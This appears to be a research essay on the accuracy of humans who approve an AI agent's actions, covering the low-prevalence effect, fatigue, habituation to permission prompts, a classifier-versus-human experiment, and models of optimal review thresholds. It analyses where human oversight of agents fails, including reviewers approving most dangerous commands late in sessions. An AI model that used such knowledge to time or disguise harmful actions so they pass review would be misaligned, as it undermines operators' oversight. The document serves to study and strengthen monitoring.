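Professionals search for very rare targets. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) gives a rate of three or four cancers per 1,000 women in North American breast screening, and cites a study in which screening missed 20–30% of breast cancers. Peltier and Becker quote miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for airport baggage screeners. None of these figures shows how much rarity contributes, since some tumours and weapons would be hard to spot however common they were. Clinical data rarely settle the question either because, as Wolfe points out, a patient with a missed cancer may leave the clinic and never return, so researchers don't learn of the error.

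Experiments that vary prevalence for professionals are more informative. Caruso and colleagues describe the results of early laboratory studies of radiologists as mixed. In their own analysis, professionals and novices did not differ reliably in how far their criterion moved, and they cite several studies in which radiologists and security officers showed the same pattern as untrained people. On this evidence, an operator shouldn't assume that experienced reviewers are immune to the effect of low prevalence.

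#### Feedback on each answer

In many laboratory experiments, people learn after each trial whether they were right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that "no target" was correct. In the meta-analysis, it increased the criterion shift by 0.97 standard deviations, though the confidence interval was wide, from 0.08 to 1.86. Caruso and colleagues conclude that experiments with constant feedback may overstate the effect in workplaces with little feedback.

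Some studies find no low-prevalence effect when participants get no feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe a study by Lyu and colleagues in which novices and experts looked for cancerous blood cells. When those cells were rare, both groups became stricter about calling a cell cancerous if they received feedback, but neither did so reliably without it. Song and Wolfe found the effect in spotting road hazards only when participants got feedback, and Papesh and colleagues found the same for matching unfamiliar faces.

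The effect can reverse when people sort items along a continuous scale. When Levari and colleagues gradually made one category rarer without giving feedback, people began to include items in it that they would previously have left out. A reviewer who did this would start to reject borderline actions that once seemed acceptable. Making harmful actions rarer would then raise the false-rejection rate and might not reduce the hit rate.

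This makes it hard to predict what will happen when people approve an agent's actions. A reviewer may never learn that an approved action was harmful, or may learn it only weeks later. Wrong rejections are easier to notice, because the agent fails to finish its task or the user complains. This one-sided feedback would plausibly push reviewers towards approval, but the studies that Caruso and colleagues summarise mostly compare accurate feedback with no feedback.

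The effect can occur without feedback. In *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect in dynamic search* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024), participants got no feedback and still missed more targets when targets were rare.

#### Malicious emails

Judging emails resembles reviewing an agent's actions more than searching X-rays does. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had people handle 300 emails in a simulated clerical job, with attacks making up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed in the 1% condition, and accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the attack rate as attacks became rarer.

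If that pattern continues at lower rates, a fall from 1% to 0.1% would increase misses as much as a fall from 10% to 1%. The formula for the best criterion follows a similar pattern. With a sensitivity of 2, each tenfold fall in a low base rate raises k by about 1.15. As automated defences remove more attacks, people become more likely to miss those that remain, which Sawyer and Hancock call a "prevalence paradox". The same could happen to a human reviewer when an operator adds an automated classifier that first blocks the most obviously harmful actions.

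At the lowest rate, 1%, each participant saw only three attacks in 300 emails, so the result depends on pooling many participants. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* cites field data consistent with this, from a study by Redmiles and colleagues in which users in countries with more spam were 59% less likely to click on it. Countries differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment.

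### Stricter criterion, early stopping or lower sensitivity?

A reviewer's hit rate can fall for three reasons. A stricter criterion for rejecting actions leads to more misses but fewer wrong rejections. Stopping a review early also leads to more misses, but saves time. A loss of sensitivity means the reviewer has become worse at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, so misses increase without either benefit.

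The hit rate alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. Suppose it falls from 0.95 to 0.74. If the false-rejection rate also falls, from 0.35 to 0.09, sensitivity is still 2 and only the criterion has changed, but if the false-rejection rate stays at 0.35, sensitivity has dropped to about 1. Early stopping is harder to identify from these two rates, because someone who looks at less of an image may find fewer targets and raise fewer false alarms. The criterion shift in the meta-analysis may therefore include some early stopping, and separating the two requires data on where people looked or for how long.

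Becker and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment with a target prevalence of 10%. In 76% of misses, people had never looked at the target, and in the rest they had looked at it but not reported it. Misses in that task therefore came mainly from stopping the search too early, and less from a stricter criterion for reporting a target.

Peltier and Becker had 141 students search for a letter T among 24 similar shapes. The average score (hit rate minus false-alarm rate) was 0.56 when half the displays contained a T and 0.40 when 10% did. In the 10% task, students who searched longer before answering "no target" scored much better (the correlation between search time and accuracy was 0.79). This doesn't prove that making hasty people search longer would help, and the forced delays that Wolfe and colleagues tried did not help.

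Becker and colleagues tested whether the effect depends on people being able to end the search. They analysed data from 193 participants, who saw targets 10% or 40% of the time. Some viewed still displays that each stayed on the screen for six seconds, whatever they answered. Others watched shapes drift across the screen for 24 minutes and pressed a key whenever they saw a target. The effect was about as large with the moving shapes, where there were no separate trials to end early. Ending each search too soon therefore can't be the whole explanation, although people can stop paying attention to a display they can't dismiss.

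In a second experiment, participants looked for two targets at once, a T and an L, one of which appeared 10% of the time and the other 40%. They missed the rarer one more often. They seem to have used a different standard for each target depending on how common it was, since merely ending searches early should have affected both targets equally.

This suggests that a reviewer may not apply one criterion to the whole queue. In the same queue, a reviewer might stay alert to a common kind of harm, such as deleting files, and miss a rarer one, such as sending a password to an outside address. The finding also suggests that adding common targets does little to help people find rare ones, as Wolfe and colleagues found when they tried it. The displays carried no risk scores, so the experiment does not show whether people can adjust their standard for each action according to its score.

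Sensitivity is generally stable in visual search, but perhaps less so for email. In *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, Sarno and Neider (2021) ran three experiments in which people classified messages as legitimate or not. In the one that varied only prevalence, people were less able to distinguish phishing from legitimate email when phishing was rare. Detection was close to chance in all three experiments, and participants were overconfident in their ability. If reviewing an agent's actions is similarly difficult, making harmful actions rarer could reduce reviewers' sensitivity, and no change of criterion would recover that loss.

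### How far image search resembles reviewing an agent's actions

In both tasks, a person makes a long series of yes-or-no decisions, nearly all with the same answer, and the rare exceptions matter most. The repetition may cause errors. Fleck and Mitroff proposed that people sometimes notice a target but press the "no target" key out of habit, and found that the increase in misses when targets were rare disappeared if people could correct their last answer. Peltier and Becker report that they and other researchers have been unable to replicate this finding. The idea is still relevant to an approval prompt, where one familiar click accepts the action.

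Unlike the letter T in a search display, a harmful command can't always be recognized by its appearance, because a command that deletes a directory may be harmless in one project and disastrous in another. A reviewer can read every word of a short command and still approve it because the danger depends on something that isn't on the screen. The finding that people never looked at most of the targets they missed probably applies better to long code changes, where the harmful line is one of hundreds. For short commands, the equivalent of an incomplete search would be failing to check what the command affects.

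Email experiments are more like agent review, since participants read text and judge what would happen if they acted on it. Sawyer (2015) tested other settings, varying how often targets appeared in simulated driving, cyberattack and battlefield tasks. When targets were more common, people were more accurate but found the work more demanding, so a queue with more harmful cases might tire reviewers sooner.

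Most of the low-prevalence conditions in the visual-search meta-analysis were between 2% and 5%, and few were below 1%. The illustrative agent's base rates of 4.65% to 25.6% lie within or above that range, but an agent with one harmful action in 1,000 reviews would be well below it. Caruso and colleagues found an approximately linear relationship between the difference in prevalence and the shift in criterion, while Sawyer and Hancock found a logarithmic relationship between prevalence and accuracy. The two relationships fit similar data at moderate rates, but their predictions diverge as harm becomes very rare.

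Lowering a review threshold makes the queue longer and harmful cases a smaller share of it, and experiments don't always separate these two changes. Peltier and Becker used 27 targets at both prevalence levels, so the low-prevalence task had 270 trials and the high-prevalence task had 54. The longer task could have caused some of the difference in accuracy. Becker and colleagues kept the task the same length in both conditions, and Sawyer and Hancock used 300 emails in each of theirs. People in both studies still missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, so the effect doesn't require more reviews.

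## Does a larger volume of reviews make each review less accurate?

A longer queue can lower the hit rate even if the base rate stays the same. More reviews in the same working day leave less time for each one, and a longer session may tire the reviewer. Someone who has approved dozens of harmless requests may also start approving new ones without reading them, which psychologists call *habituation*.

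Time pressure makes every review worse, including reviews of the riskiest actions. Fatigue mainly affects reviews late in a session and may go away after a break. Habituation depends on how many harmless requests the reviewer has seen, so they may not use extra time if they have it. All three affect the *accuracy curve*, which is the hit rate as a function of review volume, base rate or both.

### Less time for each review

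Suppose the illustrative agent has one reviewer, who works 480 minutes a day and divides them equally among V actions. If spotting the danger in a harmful action takes two minutes on average, Lijo's search curve gives a hit rate of 1 − e^(−T/2) after T minutes. Lijo's worker chose when to stop, but here the length of the queue determines the time, T = 480/V. The accuracy curve is therefore

h = 1 − e^(−240/V)

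| Review threshold | Reviews per day | Time per review | Hit rate | Expected harms in the queue | Harms stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 90 | 5 min 20 s | 0.93 | 23 | 21 |
| 0.05 | 190 | 2 min 32 s | 0.72 | 30 | 21 |
| 0.02 | 490 | 59 s | 0.39 | 39 | 15 |
| 0.01 | 990 | 29 s | 0.22 | 46 | 10 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.10 to 0.05 sends the reviewer seven more harmful actions a day but doesn't increase the number the reviewer stops. Lowering it further reduces that number. The fixed-rate threshold of 0.0222 is based on a hit rate of 0.9 at 440 reviews a day. On this curve, the hit rate at that volume would be 0.42, so the reviewer would stop 16 harmful actions a day instead of 34. Keeping the hit rate at 0.9 takes 4.6 minutes per action, which limits the reviewer to 104 actions a day.

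Time pressure alone would not reduce the number of harms stopped. If every action in the queue were harmful, this reviewer would stop 84 out of 90, 136 out of 190, 190 out of 490 and 213 out of 990. That number grows with the queue, although it can never exceed 240. The reviewer stops fewer harms at low thresholds because dilution lowers the base rate faster than that number grows. If the queue grew because the agent was proposing more actions of the same kind, the reviewer would stop more harmful ones in total, even though each review would be less reliable.

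The example also assumes that the reviewer treats every action alike. A reviewer who spent the whole day on the 90 riskiest actions and approved the other 900 unread would still stop 21 harmful ones. A reviewer with time to spare could also take on more work without losing accuracy. Someone who never spends more than three minutes on an action would have the same hit rate, 0.78, at any volume up to 160 a day. Real accuracy curves may therefore be flat at first and fall only once reviews fill the day.

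### Fatigue over a long session

Breast-screening studies come closest to isolating the effect of volume because they compare decisions made early and late in a session, and the share of women with cancer stays about the same throughout.

*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed the decisions of 360 experts in England on mammograms from more than a million women, about 1% of whom had cancer. The experts read up to 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more. During these sessions, the share of cancers they detected did not change significantly, and they raised fewer false alarms. They recalled 4.66% of women for further tests at the start of a session and 3.24% by the 200th woman. Their average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55.

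In one arm of the trial, two experts read the same list in opposite orders, and both sped up and recalled fewer women as they went on, so easier cases at the end of the list don't explain this pattern. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think the experts' criterion for recall became stricter while their sensitivity stayed the same, as in most visual-search experiments with rare targets.

The result doesn't rule out a modest loss. For every five extra women, the odds of detecting a cancer changed by an estimated factor of 0.998 (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 extra women, that compounds to an estimated fall of about 8% in the odds, with an interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise.

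*Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) found a loss of about that size in almost three million readings by 148 radiologists in Norway. Cancers detected per 1,000 readings fell from 4.0 at the tenth position in a batch to 3.6 at the 200th, a drop of 10%. The hit rate was 88.6% at the tenth position, 85.9% at the 150th and 82.4% at the 300th. These hit rates are probably too high at every position, because the study counted only cancers that at least one of the two radiologists had spotted.

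The first three positions in the Norwegian batches contained many more cancers than the rest, apparently because colleagues had sometimes pointed out suspicious images that needed a prompt reading. Backmann and colleagues excluded those positions from their model. From the fourth position on, between 4.5 and 4.9 readings per 1,000 involved a cancer, so a falling base rate can't explain much of the decline.

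The Norwegian radiologists also lost much less accuracy than the time-budget formula would predict. Their median reading time fell from 35 seconds at the tenth position to 23 at the 150th. A search curve of the same exponential form, set to 88.6% at 35 seconds, falls to 76% at 23 seconds, about ten points below the actual figure. Backmann and colleagues estimate that faster reading accounts for 17% of the fall in cancers detected. One explanation, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues offer for England, is that experts learn a lot from their first glance at an image, so the seconds they save may be the least useful. A reviewer forced to hurry might lose more accuracy than one who speeds up by choice.

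#### Steeper losses in test sessions

Laboratory results vary much more. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) re-analysed six studies in which qualified readers worked through prepared sets of images. Between 41% and 76% of the images in each set were abnormal, whereas abnormal images are rare in real screening.

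| Images in one session | Change in hit rate, start to end | Change in share of normal images correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 27 mammograms | up 15 points | up 8 points |
| 50 mammograms | down 7 points (not significant) | up 7 points (not significant) |
| 60 bone X-rays | down 1 point (not significant) | up 27 points |
| 100 chest X-rays | down 8 points | up 5 points (not significant) |

The largest loss came in a session of 100 chest CT scans, where the hit rate fell by 41 percentage points. Half of those scans contained nodules, so rarity can't explain the drop. The software scrolled through the scans at a fixed speed, unlike in screening, where readers set their own pace. Most of these studies used only a few orderings of the images, so harder cases near the end could have contributed to the losses.

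In the shortest session, readers improved on both measures, which suggests that they were warming up. An operator who cut the queue to a few actions could lose that benefit, since a reviewer who sees one request an hour would have no chance to warm up. *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)* also suggests that a moderate volume works best. In larger batches of scans, readers tended to raise fewer false alarms but miss more cancers, and their overall agreement with the true outcome tended to worsen beyond 50 scans.

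Control over pace may matter as much as session length. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only four earlier studies of this kind of fatigue in real workplaces. In one, airport baggage screeners who worked for up to 60 minutes and chose their own breaks found as many simulated threats as those limited to 20 minutes. Accuracy showed little sign of decline over the session at low or medium workloads but fell when bags came quickly, so time pressure and fatigue can compound each other. A person approving an agent's actions can usually take as long as they like over one request but has little control over when the next one arrives.

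#### What fatigue does to the average review

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) builds an accuracy curve into a system that decides which cases to send to a person. In one example, the expert starts at 90% accuracy, warms up to 100% after a twentieth of the session, and then declines along an S-shaped curve towards 70%. Only cases sent to the expert add to the fatigue, so sending a case makes the expert less reliable on later ones. Zhang and colleagues simulated the experts and took the shape of the curve from psychology research without measuring it in reviewers. The decline in this example is much steeper than in the screening data.

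An operator setting a threshold needs the average hit rate over the whole queue, which falls more slowly than the hit rate on the latest case. At the Norwegian rates, a radiologist reading 300 mammograms would detect 82% of the cancers at the end of the batch but about 86% over the whole batch. Extra cases at the end don't affect the reviews already done, but under a fixed time budget they leave less time for every other case. If the actions could wait, the operator could put the riskiest first, before the reviewer tires. But approval prompts usually appear one at a time while the agent works, so a dangerous one may come last.

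### Repeated harmless prompts

Unlike the radiology studies, the studies of approval prompts and alerts described below did not hold the base rate constant while volume changed. Their results combine habituation with fatigue, time pressure and the low-prevalence effect.

#### Anthropic's test of human reviewers

The most direct evidence about coding agents comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

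The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and allowed six that they had stopped. The testers stopped about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed the same.

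Even early in a session, people approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so keeping sessions short would have left most of the problem in place. The decline was still large in relative terms, because the share of dangerous commands they stopped fell from about 17% to 5%, less than a third of the earlier rate.

The cause of the decline is less clear. A tester who had answered 50 prompts had also been working for longer and had learned that prompts were harmless. Each session had only one dangerous command, so for a tester who met it after 50 other prompts, at most one prompt in 51 had been dangerous. The base rate therefore fell as volume rose, and the low-prevalence effect could account for part of the decline.

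Because each tester saw a single dangerous command, the early and late figures come from different people. People who approve quickly get through more prompts, so the late group may have included more testers who were careless from the start. Random timing of the dangerous prompt would reduce this problem, but Anthropic's article doesn't report how the timing was chosen or how many people were in each group. If the late group had 100 people, 5% would be five of them, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%.

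Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish this comparison, since the same article promotes the classifier. The gap between people and the classifier depends on which dangerous commands the study used and how much the testers cared about an environment that wasn't theirs. The article doesn't report the testers' false-rejection rate, so we can't tell whether they had a strict criterion or weren't reading. In an earlier article, Anthropic wrote that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The experiment measured how typical testers performed, and an attentive reviewer may be able to do much better.

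People don't approve everything automatically. According to Anthropic's usage data, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. People may read plans more carefully, but a plan may also contain more to object to than a routine command.

Some users respond to the volume of prompts by turning them off. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had created a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. An operator who sets a low threshold for review can therefore end up with actions that get no review at all, and measurements of the remaining reviews don't include them.

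#### Clinical alerts

Doctors face a similar stream of interruptions from software that warns about drug interactions or reminds them of overdue tests. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) covers 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York, who received about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts over three and a half years.

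Clinicians' acceptance rate for reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder they received per patient visit, and a further 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference. This suggests that the number of reminders a clinician receives at one time matters more than their total workload.

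Ancker and colleagues also looked for habituation directly, by following six newly introduced reminders for at least six months each. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of them, a flu-vaccine reminder, and it probably fell because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere. But Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which responses to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

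Doctors can accept a smaller share of alerts without becoming less accurate. They often have good reasons to override an alert, and if the extra alerts are less useful, a doctor who judges every one correctly will accept a smaller share. In a study of warfarin interactions, expert reviewers identified inappropriate overrides, which is closer to measuring errors. The only factor associated with these overrides was the number of non-critical alerts that arrived at the same time. Ancker and colleagues also cite a systematic review that found no relationship across studies between the volume of alerts and the share overridden.

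#### Air-traffic alerts

Air-traffic controllers receive automated warnings when two aircraft may come too close together, and many of the warnings are false. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar tracks around 497 alerts at five facilities and found that 47% of the alerts were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore alerts or respond late. The researchers had expected a "cry wolf" effect, in which frequent false alarms make people ignore real ones.

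This is evidence that skilled people can tolerate many false alarms in real work. However, the comparison is between facilities with different shares of false alerts, so it doesn't isolate volume. More than half of the alerts were real, a far higher share than a person approving an agent's actions is likely to see. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, report that 62% of conflict alerts were nuisances at the centres that handle aircraft between airports, which still leaves more than one in three worth attention. Controllers also watch the same aircraft on radar, so they can often judge an alert from what they already know, unlike someone interrupted by a prompt about an unfamiliar command.

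### Stable approval and revert rates

Some evidence comes from code review at a software company where the volume of AI-written work rose sharply. Before a change enters a shared codebase, a developer submits it as a *pull request*, and a colleague may comment on it, approve it or ask for revisions. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 of the company's pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their output with AI.

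Pull requests per active developer roughly doubled, from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The company's total volume grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer also doubled. Yet the share of pull requests merged (accepted into the codebase) fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that reverted (undid) an earlier change declined slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature.

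The reviews changed much more. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written human review comment fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. Reviewers with a fixed amount of attention would produce this pattern, although they can also read a pull request carefully and approve it without comment.

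Some of the results, however, suggest that reviewers still scrutinized AI-written code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, those written with AI received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but that they can't rule out hidden harms.

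When harmful items are rare, stable merge rates are weak evidence that reviewers are still accurate. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful and a reviewer wrongly rejects 3% of the harmless ones. If the reviewer stops 90% of the harmful requests, the overall approval rate is 96.1%. If the reviewer stops only 20% of them, it is 96.8%. An operator watching the approval rate would hardly notice this increase of 0.7 percentage points, even though the reviewer would now be missing most of the harmful requests.

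Claude Code's approval rate rose from 93% in Anthropic's earlier article to 97% in the later one, and this rise is just as hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, but the agent may also have become safer, or the product may have started requesting approval for different actions.

Revert rates are closer to what matters, because they reflect problems that people found after approval. But they depend on how many pull requests have defects as well as on the share of those defects that reviewers catch. If 10% of pull requests have a serious defect and reviewers catch 80% of those, 2% of all pull requests are approved with one. If better coding tools reduce the share with defects to 5% but reviewers catch only 60% of those, the result is still 2%. At this company, AI tools had also begun to review most changes, and they may have caught defects that human reviewers would now miss.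 Stable revert rates could then mean that people and AI tools together worked as well as before, even though the human reviewers had become less accurate.

Someone also has to notice a defect, trace it to a change and undo that change instead of patching the defect. This takes time, so when volume is growing quickly, the reverts of last month's changes make up a smaller share of this month's larger total. He and colleagues name this dilution as one reason for caution. If an agent leaks a password or deletes a customer's data, there may also be nothing to revert.

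People may review changes less closely even when the share they review stays the same. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines open-source AI research projects on GitHub. About 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI involvement received a formal review from another person, roughly the same share as in early 2024. But by June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 46% of its early-2024 level, and to 36% for pull requests that used AI. Comments per line are an imperfect measure of attention, since the rate also falls if changes get longer or the code gets better. Changes did get longer at the company that He and colleagues studied, where the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

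## Which threshold is best when reviewer accuracy depends on it?

If accuracy falls as reviews increase, an operator can correctly measure the hit rate and apply the fixed-rate rule but still choose the wrong threshold.

### How acting on a hit rate changes it

Suppose the illustrative agent's reviewer has this accuracy curve, where V is the number of reviews a day:

h = 0.9 − 0.0006V

The curve is invented, like the rest of the example. Every extra 100 reviews a day lower the hit rate by six percentage points.

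The operator runs a short pilot in which the reviewer sees only a few actions a day, and measures a hit rate of almost exactly 0.9. With L = 100 and c = 2, the fixed-rate rule gives a threshold of 0.0222 and 440 reviews a day. The net benefit of review is the harm the reviewer stops, minus the cost of the reviews:

hLM − cV

Here M is the expected number of harms in the queue (H(t) in the earlier formulas), which is about 38.1 at this threshold. Assuming h = 0.9, the operator expects a net benefit of 2,546 units a day. At 440 reviews, however, the hit rate is 0.9 − 0.264 = 0.636, so the net benefit is 1,541. It is lower because the reviewer misses about ten harmful actions a day that the operator expected them to stop.

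The pilot's hit rate was right for the pilot's volume, but the operator then changed the volume. A more cautious operator who reviewed all 990 actions could do even worse. The hit rate would fall to 0.306 and the net benefit would be −571 rather than the apparent 2,165, so reviewing nothing would be better.

Measuring the hit rate again and reapplying the rule still gives a threshold that changes the hit rate. With a hit rate of 0.636, the rule gives a threshold of 0.0314 and 308 reviews a day, but at that volume the hit rate is 0.715. To find a threshold consistent with the hit rate it produces, the operator has to solve two equations together for the hit rate, h, and the number of reviews a day, V. In this example, the rule gives V = 500h − 10 and the accuracy curve gives h = 0.9 − 0.0006V. The solution is a hit rate of 0.697, 338 reviews a day and a threshold of 0.0287.

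This is the *self-consistent threshold*. An operator who uses it, measures the resulting hit rate and applies the fixed-rate rule again will get the same threshold. Repeated adjustment from a different starting threshold may not reach it. Its net benefit is 1,798, which is 257 more than that of the original choice, but another threshold has a higher net benefit.

### Deriving the joint optimum

The *joint optimum* is the threshold with the lowest total loss, counting its effect on reviewer accuracy. It also has the highest net benefit, because the loss without any review is 4,605 units a day regardless of the threshold.

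Suppose the operator lowers the threshold just enough to add one review. The newly reviewed action has a risk of about t, so reviewing it averts t·h·L of expected harm and costs c. The extra review also slightly lowers the hit rate for every other action in the queue. If M harms are expected among those actions, the lower hit rate increases expected harm by |dh/dV|·L·M.

The same result follows from differentiating the net benefit with respect to V, using the fact that dM/dV = t:

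t·h·L + (dh/dV)·L·M − c = 0

When the hit rate falls with volume, dh/dV is negative, and the condition becomes

t·h·L = c + |dh/dV|·L·M

The left-hand side and c together make up the fixed-rate rule (with B = 0). The last term is the accuracy lost across all the other reviews when one more is added.

In the example, |dh/dV| is 0.0006, so the condition is 100·t·h = 2 + 0.06M. Substituting the formulas for h and M and solving numerically gives a threshold of about 0.049.

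| | Fixed-rate threshold | Self-consistent threshold | Joint optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review threshold | 0.0222 | 0.0287 | 0.049 |
| Reviews per day | 440 | 338 | 195 |
| Actual hit rate | 0.636 | 0.697 | 0.783 |
| Expected harms in the queue | 38.1 | 35.5 | 30.2 |
| Harms stopped | 24.2 | 24.7 | 23.7 |
| Net benefit | 1,541 | 1,798 | 1,975 |

The three thresholds stop almost the same number of harmful actions, but the joint optimum requires fewer than half as many reviews as the fixed-rate threshold. Compared with the self-consistent threshold, it lets through about one more harmful action each day, which counts as a loss of 109 units, and saves 143 reviews, which counts as a gain of 286 units.

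Dividing the condition by hL shows that the joint optimum is the fixed-rate rule with a higher price of review:

t = (c + |dh/dV|·L·M) / (hL)

At the joint optimum, each review has a direct cost of 2 units, and the reviewer's lost attention adds another 1.81. An operator who counted the cost of each review as 3.81 units would therefore choose the right threshold with the ordinary rule.

Accuracy may also depend on the base rate, as the low-prevalence effect suggests. The slope dh/dV then has to include the effects of both a longer queue and dilution. One more review at the threshold t changes the base rate b by (t − b)/V. At a threshold of 0.02, each added review lowers the illustrative queue's base rate by about 0.012 percentage points. The dilution part of the slope is the change in base rate multiplied by the hit rate's sensitivity to the base rate.

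### Why a consistent threshold can still be too low

At the self-consistent threshold, reviewing the last action in the queue appears to break even, because the review averts 2 units of expected harm and costs 2. But it also lowers the hit rate by 0.0006 for a queue with 35.5 expected harms. That adds about 0.021 missed harms, for a net loss of 2.13 units.

An operator who examines that action alone can't see the loss, which is slightly more misses among the other 337. Economists call a loss like this an externality, because it isn't counted in the decision that causes it. The fixed-rate rule omits it, no matter how accurately the operator measures h.

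In this example, the self-consistent threshold is too low even for an operator who cares only about stopping harm. If reviews were free, the best volume would be about 325 a day. Beyond that, each added review causes more misses elsewhere than it prevents. The self-consistent threshold leads to 338 reviews a day, so the last 13 cost money and slightly reduce the number of harms stopped.

#### Consistent thresholds that look like the best choice

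If the accuracy curve is less regular, an operator can settle on a poor threshold from which every small change reduces the net benefit. Suppose the hit rate is 0.9 up to 150 reviews a day, falls steadily to 0.6 at 200 and stays there. The only self-consistent threshold is then 0.033, with 290 reviews a day and a net benefit of 1,461. Raising the threshold until the reviewer sees 250 actions a day reduces the net benefit to 1,455, so the original threshold looks best. But the net benefit would be 2,195 at 150 reviews a day, which the operator would discover only by cutting the review volume by about half.

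*Act or Escalate?* (2026) rules out this trap in a simpler model. An agent passes a decision to a person when its estimated chance of being right is too low, and the person always supplies the right answer at a fixed labour cost. The paper proves that there is a single best threshold if the agent's estimates are calibrated. Like the proof by Yu and colleagues, this proof no longer applies once the value of one referral depends on the others.

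A sharp fall in accuracy could come from a reviewer's deliberate choice. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to hand a task to an AI system and how much effort to spend checking the result. More effort finds more errors, with diminishing returns. The worker weighs the chance of success against the effort, and the best choice can switch abruptly between doing the task by hand, delegating and checking, and delegating without checking. Two workers with almost the same skill at checking can therefore behave very differently, even if both are rational.

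Huang and colleagues vary the worker's ability, and their main model has a single task and no queue. But if a longer queue makes checking less productive, a similar jump could appear in an accuracy curve, with the reviewer checking properly up to some volume and then largely stopping.

Choosing the joint optimum also takes more information. The fixed-rate rule requires only one measurement of the hit rate, but the correction requires the slope of the accuracy curve, so the operator has to know the hit rate at more than one volume. People find even simpler settings hard to choose. *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds* (2017) concludes that users of alarm systems often can't identify the best setting, partly because the necessary information is hard to collect.

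### When the correction is small

The correction matters when |dh/dV|·M is large compared with c/L. At the self-consistent threshold in the example, they are 0.021 and 0.020, so ignoring reviewer fatigue leaves out about half the cost of the last review.

Real curves may be much flatter. In the Norwegian breast-screening data, a radiologist's average hit rate over a batch fell by roughly one percentage point for every extra 100 readings, or about 0.0001 per reading. If the illustrative reviewer's hit rate fell at that pace from 0.9, the self-consistent threshold would be 0.023, with a net benefit of 2,387, and the joint optimum would be 0.027, with a net benefit of 2,400. An operator could ignore that difference of about half a percent.

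The Norwegian slope is one-sixth of the assumed slope, but it produces a gap about one-fourteenth as large. The gap shrinks faster than the slope because a small error in the threshold reduces net benefit very little near its maximum.

A steeper curve has the opposite effect. Under the time-budget curve from the previous section, where the reviewer divides 480 minutes equally among all actions, the joint optimum is a threshold of 0.084, with 108 reviews a day and a net benefit of 1,985. The self-consistent threshold of 0.035 gives a net benefit of only 1,384, and keeping the original 0.0222 would give 720. If an operator knows that reviewers already fill their day, the correction is probably too large to ignore.

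Reviewers' accuracy could also fall steeply as the number of approval prompts rises. The share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's coding testers stopped fell by 12 percentage points over 50 or more prompts. If volume caused the whole fall, each additional prompt lowered that share by up to 0.0024 on average, four times the slope in the example. The experiment didn't isolate the effect of volume, so the true effect may be smaller.

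### When a lower hit rate needs no correction

The correction so far counts only misses. If wrong rejections also cost something, the reviewer's false-rejection rate f enters the condition:

t·h·L = c + (1 − t)·f·B + |dh/dV|·L·M + (df/dV)·B·(V − M)

The new last term is the change in wrong rejections among the V − M harmless actions already in the queue. If reviewers reject fewer harmless actions as the queue grows, df/dV is negative and the term offsets some of the harm from the extra misses. Experts in English breast screening showed a similar pattern, raising fewer false alarms as a session went on.

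The opposite can happen too. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop with 197 radiologists in which the share of normal mammograms correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. If volume had that effect on a person reviewing an agent, misses and wrong rejections could both increase, and the best threshold would be even higher.

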